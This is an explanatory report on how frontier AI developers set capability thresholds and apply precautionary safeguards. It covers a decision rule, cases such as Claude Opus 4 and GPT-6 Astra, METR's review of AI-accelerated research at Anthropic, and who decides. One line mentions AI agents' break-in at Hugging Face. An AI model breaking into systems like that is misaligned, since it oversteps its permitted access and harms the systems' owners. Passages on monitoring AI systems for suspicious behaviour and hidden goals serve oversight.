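If the developer adds safeguards, its expected cost from acting needlessly is (1 − p) × C. If it does not, its expected loss from a missed crossing is p × L. It should act when the second figure is larger, which happens when:

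p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 19, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. When the probability that a model has reached the threshold is 10%, the expected loss is 1.9 without the safeguards and 0.9 with them. A developer can therefore be 90% confident that a model is below the threshold and still have good reason to add the safeguards.

Failing a test may not be enough to clear a model either. In the previous section's example, a model that failed an easy, well-run test still had about a 5% chance of being over the threshold, which is right at this cut-off. A model that failed a badly run test had a 22% chance, well above it.

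Cheaper measures are worthwhile at lower probabilities. Extra monitoring that cost 0.1 and prevented the same loss would be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.5%. A long pause in development that cost 5 would need a probability of about 21%. It makes sense for a developer to respond in steps, starting with monitoring and tighter security and pausing only when the evidence is stronger or the cheaper measures look inadequate.

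The rule also sets a maximum value for further testing. At a probability of 10%, the better choice has an expected cost of 0.9. A perfect test would remove that cost, so the developer should pay up to 0.9 for it, including the cost of any delay, and less for a real test. If another three months of experiments would cost more than the safeguards, the developer should add the safeguards and either skip the experiments or run them after release.

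### When nobody knows the size of the loss

The cut-off depends heavily on L. With C at 1, it is 10% if L is 9, 1% if L is 99, and 0.01% if L is 9,999. An analyst might estimate the loss from a wave of fraud to within a factor of ten. The loss from an engineered pathogen could range from a contained outbreak to millions of deaths, and no current test can show whether the chance of a crossing is 1% or 0.01%. In that situation the rule supports caution but can't settle a close decision.

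If L has no upper limit, the cut-off falls to zero, and the rule requires safeguards for every model with any conceivable chance of having crossed the capability threshold. But someone could use the same calculation to argue for releasing a model. Withholding one that finds security flaws might leave a power grid open to attack, and that outcome could be assigned an unlimited loss as well.

A precautionary approach avoids estimating L by shifting the burden of proof. Where the harm could be severe and irreversible, the developer must act unless it has good evidence that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic's "sufficiently far below" rule worked this way. This approach avoids having to put a price on a pandemic, but someone must still decide what counts as good evidence, and it gives no guidance on how much protection is enough.

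Robust decision making, the method from climate and disaster planning, doesn't need a probability for each possible future. In this invented example, the figures are losses in the same units as before:

| Future | Release as usual | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has not crossed | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Crossed, moderate harm | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Crossed, severe harm | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
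| Crossed, severe harm, safeguards fail | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Suppose the developer rejects any option that could lose more than 50, which rules out releasing as usual. Releasing with safeguards is acceptable in the first three futures, and in two of them it leads to a smaller loss than holding the model back. If the developer also takes the fourth future seriously, it has to hold the model back. The table shows that the next step is to investigate whether attackers could defeat the safeguards, a question that more tests of the model's ability would not help answer.

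Whoever chooses the futures largely determines the result, which is the weakness of this approach. Leaving out the fourth row would favour release as surely as a low estimate of L would. Someone must also choose the limit of 50, which is again a judgement about acceptable risk.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having determined that the model needed them. It had started preparing after testing an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold that ordinary safeguards were sufficient. But that model had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold. The company decided to apply the protections to its next top model whatever the tests showed, because it wanted them ready before they were needed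 and expected to improve them through use.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", as quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*. Anthropic did not treat Claude Sonnet 4 the same way, because it judged that the model had made smaller gains and did not approach the threshold.

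The protections included more than 100 security controls and classifiers that at first blocked only a narrow range of biological information. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because model weights are very large files, a slow connection gives staff more time to notice a theft. Anthropic expected the classifiers to require moderate extra computing and occasionally block legitimate requests. It offered exemptions to vetted users and reserved the right to remove the protections if the model proved below the threshold.

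Because the step burdens most users little, the decision rule is easy to apply here, even without a figure for L. Anthropic described the step as proactive, which is fair for the early preparation. But its policy already required the stricter safeguards for any model it could not place sufficiently far below the threshold, so by the time of release the company had less choice than "proactive" suggests.

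### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's next precautionary decision concerned ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, a level it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. It reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to that level, and that several seemingly minor improvements could together push a model past it. Measuring marginal risk against a fixed baseline guards against the same kind of gradual drift.

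The test results were mixed. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the system ten difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature. The system answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5. On the hardest virology questions it did no better than o3. Specialists from Signature Science, another outside group, did not find that the system helped significantly with designing new biological threats. Seven experts who used it for several hours thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

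Boaz Barak of OpenAI called releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards "deeply irresponsible", Fortune (2025) reported. Like the decision rule, his argument rests on unequal losses, but OpenAI published no estimate of the probability that the model had crossed the threshold. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High when it appeared the following month, using almost the same wording.

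### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's canary thresholds. OpenAI therefore could not rule out that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity, and applied the corresponding safeguards. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short because it did not work consistently enough.

On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of its attempts to exploit web applications and GPT-5.2-Codex in 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The two models did equally well on the security puzzles. OpenAI may have had other reasons for treating them differently, including the results on the simulated network, but on these figures the new model did not look much more dangerous than the old one. Any fixed cut-off will treat some similar models differently. With a wider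 margin, GPT-5.2-Codex would probably have had the safeguards too.

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, automated monitors sent high-risk requests to a less capable model. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, so the burden on users seems to have been modest.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI took more burdensome precautions with Astra. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all uses in which the model acted through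 software tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives some idea of the burden of the company's precautions. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also reported a two-week pause in some training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. The company was acting partly in response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face the month before, so this burden can't all be attributed to caution about Astra.

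On 1 September, after gathering better evidence, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also discovered two unknown flaws. In separate exercises led by experts, it found a way to take control of a computer through a hardened browser, and combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

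This is much stronger evidence than a high score on a set of puzzles, because the model did some of what the threshold describes. It still left room for judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the examples OpenAI published at that point involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole.

Waiting 25 days for a firmer finding probably reduced safety only a little, because OpenAI had imposed the main development controls at the start. When it released Astra on 3 September, it limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

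### Is "cannot rule out" too weak a finding?

Anthropic has itself raised the strongest objection to its practice of applying safeguards when it is unsure whether they are needed. In its account of the third version of its policy, it wrote that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models were clearly near a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. It applied the safeguards anyway, then found that its uncertainty made a weak case to outsiders for industry-wide action. A government is unlikely to restrain every developer because one of them cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold.

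The phrase also hides how worried a company is. With a cut-off of 5%, a developer would take the same action and make the same public announcement at a probability of 6% as at 95%. OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.3-Codex were confusing in a similar way. The company reported no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). After the release of Claude Opus 4, a commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one treated as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment.

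Ambiguity about a model's label can extend to its safeguards. A critic complained in the online post *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not made clear whether it claimed to have the security controls required at the High level, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. A company that treats a model as High as a precaution should meet the same requirements and document them in the same way as a company that has proved its model is High. Otherwise it could use the label to claim credit for caution without accepting the obligations.

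A "cannot rule out" finding is informative when the same tests have ruled out other models. OpenAI's canary thresholds had excluded every earlier model, and Anthropic's tests had separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. The finding stops being informative once every new model passes, as happened with most of Anthropic's quick biological tests. The developer then needs harder tests, or should say openly that it applies the safeguards by default, as Anthropic later did for models as strong as Mythos 5.

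The objection that safety margins are wasteful is weaker while abilities keep rising. In the example with an early warning threshold of 40, measured ability would take a little over five months to grow from 40 to 100. Even if the tests were accurate and the margin unnecessary, the developer would have introduced safeguards only about five months before it needed them. The waste is much larger if the dangerous level is actually 1,000, or if progress stalls, because the safeguards could then restrict harmless work for years.

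Needless safeguards can also do harm. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Someone who can't use the model to fix a security flaw may leave that flaw open to attackers. This harm should be counted in C, and it is one reason to give vetted defenders early access.

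A developer that acts on small probabilities will inevitably take some unnecessary precautions. If it acted on 20 models that each had a 5% chance of having crossed a capability threshold, it should expect 19 of the precautions to be unnecessary. To show that the policy was wrong, a critic would have to show that the probabilities were too high, that the safeguards were more burdensome than the developer assumed, or that a missed crossing would do less damage. Pointing to the 19 unnecessary precautions would not be enough, because the developer should have expected them.

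Developers could make such criticism possible by publishing a rough probability with each precautionary decision, even a range as wide as 5% to 20%. They could also say what result would lead them to remove the safeguards, and when they expect to have it. OpenAI did part of this with Astra, announcing its doubt in August and then, in September, the evidence that resolved it.

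## The disputed threshold for AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a judgement it based on what it expected to happen next. If models help people build better models, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can test for them or prepare safeguards. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends on how fast its research as a whole is moving, as well as on what any single model can do.

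### What the threshold requires

Zinner describes two ways to reach the threshold under the policy in force since July 2026. The first is a model that could do the work of Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff for a comparable price. The second is a doubling of the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings as much progress "as one would see in two years at baseline". Anthropic needs only to "observe or expect" the doubling. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and a continuing trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

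Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half thinking, meeting colleagues and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the researcher finishes the same work in 55% of the time and is about 1.8 times as productive.

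The company's progress may increase by less than that, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where research work and computing power matter equally:

pace of progress ∝ √(research work × computing power)

Doubling everyone's productivity without adding computers then raises the pace by a factor of only 1.41. To double the pace, productivity would have to quadruple. The equal weighting is only an assumption, but the pace seems likely to rise less than productivity wherever researchers have to wait for experiments.

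Productivity figures from Anthropic and elsewhere are therefore hard to compare with the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, which the company thinks almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the same increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI tools had made them three times faster but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

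Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, which the article considers very unlikely. In the simple model above, a literal fourfold gain would be just enough to double the pace.

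The choice of baseline matters as much as the measurement. Suppose a company's models gain 30 points a year on some index of ability. If they gained 15 points a year in the baseline period, the pace has doubled, but if they gained 20, it has risen by only half and the company is well short of the threshold.

Anthropic compares its current pace with the progress it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. The first has to be estimated, because nobody can observe how fast the company would be moving today without AI. The second is easier to measure, but a slow baseline period would make the acceleration look larger, and a recent one may already include some help from AI, which would make it look smaller.

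### From "very low" risk to nearly a factor of two

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the model.

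METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to this kind of question. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

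METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before then. The doubling route in the July policy covers this possibility. METR asked for evidence that would give better early warning.

By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebases, and the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued. The August report covered events up to 15 July. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

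METR reviewed the report anyway, as part of a longer investigation at Anthropic, and could read a private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

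At that pace, Anthropic would take less than a week over a year to make two years of baseline progress. "Less than a factor of 2" described the estimate accurately but suggested a larger margin below the threshold than the company's own figures supported. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which is supposed to come before the danger. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by 15 July. The researchers seem to have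 disagreed over a small difference in an uncertain estimate, but little about how dangerous the models were.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's broader investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says it took about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to METR's list in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also saw staff surveys, forecasts for future models, and estimates of how efficiently Anthropic's training methods turned compute into ability.

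This was far more than an outside evaluator normally sees, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

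METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These disclosures are useful because outsiders cannot see the evidence and have to trust METR's judgement of it.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial guide, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model that succeeds on harder benchmarks scores higher, even if it has not taken all the same tests as other models. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration,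 analysts fit a straight line to the scores in each of two periods and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged from this and its other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

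Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included new internal models. These models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Counting only publicly released models would have shown a slower trend.

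### Why 1.9 does not settle the question

The threshold is 2 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with a pace well below the threshold or far above it. If 1.9 is the middle of a smooth probability distribution and the interval covers 95% of it, the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is roughly 40%.

The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or statistical method. Brinsa notes that changing the assumed difficulty of the tasks gives values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

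In an informal reanalysis on LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph to allow for a one-off jump in ability when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. The slope after the jump was about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. The jump matters because a new, larger class of model can raise scores without making later progress any faster. The redrawn graph is weak evidence, since it rests on few models with large error bars, and METR's newer data made a lasting change look more plausible than a jump alone. But it shows how a reasonable person could start from METR's graph and reach an estimate below the threshold.

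| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump with the Mythos models | About 1.6 to 1.7 |
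| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The data may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Which explanation is right makes a large difference to the threshold, since 1.4 is well below 2.

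Anthropic's slow start may also explain part of the result. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun that year, notes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, around when developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. An earlier Epoch AI study also linked faster progress on three of four measures to reasoning models. Anthropic's trend changed only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that this could be the same improvement arriving later, since coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration.

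If that is right, Anthropic's pace may really have doubled for reasons mostly unrelated to AI doing research. The March 2024 to October 2025 baseline would then be too low for the threshold, because a company with ordinary human researchers could have moved faster once it adopted the new training method. METR allows for part of this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

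For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that METR's public version, as quoted by dprkay, gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

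Even if everyone accepted METR's numbers, the result could depend on which comparison Anthropic gives priority. Suppose Anthropic makes two years of historical progress in one year, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra year. Without AI, the company would make 1.2 years of progress in that time. Its actual pace is therefore twice the historical one but only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. If the policy requires a doubling on both comparisons, a historical ratio of exactly 2 would not be enough. If the historical comparison is sufficient, 80% is easily a "substantial part".

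Researchers also disagree about whether the index measures the right kind of progress. It covers tasks that evaluators can specify clearly and grade, but much of research is deciding what to try next. METR thought the index might exaggerate progress for this reason, but also saw evidence that it had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI and Google data that benchmark trends greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his argument is a reason to be cautious about METR's figure but not a competing estimate.

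Anthropic staff gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that in October the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a researcher who finishes their own tasks much faster may still have to wait for a training run.

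thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Her comment came in November, after three more internal models, so it is compatible with the view of colleagues who thought that Anthropic had probably not crossed it by 15 July. The company could have crossed it between those dates.

### What Anthropic redacted

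METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered, but it could not show the estimates of progress in training methods, the details of possible bottlenecks, or the forecasts for future models.

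The missing details on bottlenecks matter especially because the threshold also requires that a continuing trend be likely to bring greater acceleration. METR saw no evidence that limits on computing power, data or better methods would be a major obstacle in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Outsiders can't judge whether its final view is more reliable than the earlier ones.

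Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is reasonable for research methods, since publishing a technique that doubles the pace of AI research would spread the danger that the threshold is meant to warn about. It is less convincing for a summary statistic, such as the company's estimate of its own acceleration, which would do little to help competitors match it.

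METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism.

### Three filings and a system card

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its prospectus, which describes the risks to investors, included the risk that AI would accelerate the company's research. Zinner traces two changes that Anthropic made to this passage in 15 days.

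In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after the fact. In the amended prospectus of 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. The company reached this determination by looking at how fast it was progressing overall and what it thought future models would do, not at what current models had already shown. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The company did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

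Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated one day before that filing. In the card, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. Both documents can be correct, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the expected pace of research across the whole company. Still, anyone who relies on system cards for warnings could miss the acceleration, because each new model could fall short of replacing the researchers while a series of them doubled the pace of research.

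By August, Anthropic already had a private estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. If it also expected the trend to continue, it might have declared the threshold met on that basis three months earlier than it did. The newer internal models raised the measured acceleration and may also have changed the forecast. Without seeing the forecasts, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence changed or Anthropic became more willing to act on it.

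### What followed

The determination led first to more assessment. Anthropic said in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications", was still assessing the data and would publish further reports. In the Mythos 5.2 card, it promised more on overall trends in acceleration. On 5 November, McCandlish had already promised an analysis, within weeks, of where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the main public notice was a paragraph in a document for investors.

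Anthropic's plan for when it reaches the threshold, set out in its policy, centres on a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both employees and AI systems. This responds to a danger Anthropic describes in the filing, that as Claude does more of the work, people may lose sight of parts of it and find them hard to understand or control.

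The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models pursue the goals it intends, including adversarial tests and attempts to examine what happens inside a model. It aims to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, and to describe its progress in risk reports subject to external review. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but will not commit to adopting them alone.

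Most of these plans increase scrutiny, and none of them directly limits how fast Anthropic develops new models. That may be reasonable for an early warning, but it means declaring the threshold met would not necessarily slow the acceleration that led to the declaration.

### Deciding on a forecast

The main argument for acting on a forecast is that measurements of progress arrive late. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which show a change only after it has happened. A benchmark score reflects research done months earlier, and analysts need several scores to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good model.

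Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and on 1 January its research speeds up enough to gain 30 points a year. New research takes four months to reach a finished model, and analysts can detect a departure from the old trend only once it exceeds 3 points. From May, the models pull ahead of that trend by 1.25 points a month, so analysts notice about two and a half months later, in mid-July. By then the researchers have done work that would have taken about 13 months at the old pace.

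If the company also needs several months to prepare its safeguards, waiting for proof could make them about a year late. Anthropic has already been late to recognize one acceleration, by its own admission. The threshold also explicitly covers what the company expects, and that wording would be pointless if the company refused to use forecasts.

A forecast can't be checked the way a measurement can. METR could examine scores from existing models, but a prediction about unnamed future models depends on assumptions about computing power, staff, research ideas and the models' own contributions. thezvi observes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's new estimate is right, those forecasts were too low. That would support acting early, but it would also show that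 specialists can be badly wrong.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If Anthropic's recent gains came mostly from catching up on reasoning models or moving to a larger class of model, anyone extrapolating them would predict an acceleration that never comes. thezvi mentions a naive extrapolation from this period of rapid progress in which AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year, while Naam, looking at the same period, expects real research to lag far behind the benchmark trends.

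A company can also use an unpublished forecast to serve its own interests. It might declare the threshold met to impress investors with the speed of its research, or unmet to avoid expensive precautions. Anthropic could have reached its decision without either motive. But the word "expect" gives the company a lot of freedom, because it could cover a 51% chance of doubling next month or a 90% chance in three years.

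Precautions that take little effort require less certainty than burdensome ones. Recording development work more thoroughly and testing models for hidden goals would be valuable even if the forecast were wrong. Given the measures in Anthropic's policy, acting on a forecast seems right, and METR's 1.9 was already close enough to 2 to justify most of them.

Anthropic could make the forecast checkable without revealing its research methods by publishing the gain it expects on its index over the next 12 months, the probability it assigns to at least a doubling, and the baseline. If it predicted 30 points against a baseline of 15 and its models gained only 18, outsiders would know that the predicted acceleration had not happened. They would still have to trust the company's benchmark scores, or ask METR to check them.

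## Approving, checking and changing thresholds

A developer that sets its own threshold usually also decides whether a model has crossed it, and can change the threshold afterwards. How much the threshold restrains the developer depends on who else can object to these decisions and whether outsiders can see when the developer has changed it.

### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Staff choose in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a capability threshold, then send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a closer study, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company compiles a Safeguards Report on how harm could still happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk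 remains. The group then recommends whether to release the model.

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same person appoints the advisory group's chair and members to one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. An adviser who depends on the chief executive for reappointment has some reason to avoid a dispute over a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require the committee's approval beforehand.

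Anthropic gives its board a firmer role in changing the policy than in judging individual models.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model has crossed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, using a risk report drafted by staff | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Board's part in a release | Board and Trust hear of the decision, and must approve it if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Board committee can review and reverse the decision |
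| Changes to thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves in consultation with the Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or a delegate decides; board committee can reverse |

At OpenAI, the executive who wants to release a model can also change the threshold blocking its release, unless the board's committee intervenes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's December 2025 review, found that Anthropic was the only one of 12 companies to describe a dedicated risk executive in any detail. Microsoft, G42 and the Canadian developer Cohere mentioned a related role, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not. Google DeepMind may well have a senior person in charge, but outsiders can't hold any one person responsible if the company doesn't name one. The review also found that most frameworks don't make clear who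 makes the final decision or can veto it.

For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publish what it tested, the results for each tracked danger and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is beyond the High level, the company will also publish information about safeguards. It can redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't list the recommendation among the things it will publish, so outsiders might never find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

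Anthropic publishes its assessments in system cards and risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had some discretion over outside review of those reports. OpenAI's commitment to outside testing is also loose, because it will work with third parties if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

Outsiders can't be sure who does the checking at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

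### How much the law decides

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models used only inside the company. SaferAI's review notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

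*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Under this approach, developers still largely decide where to set thresholds.

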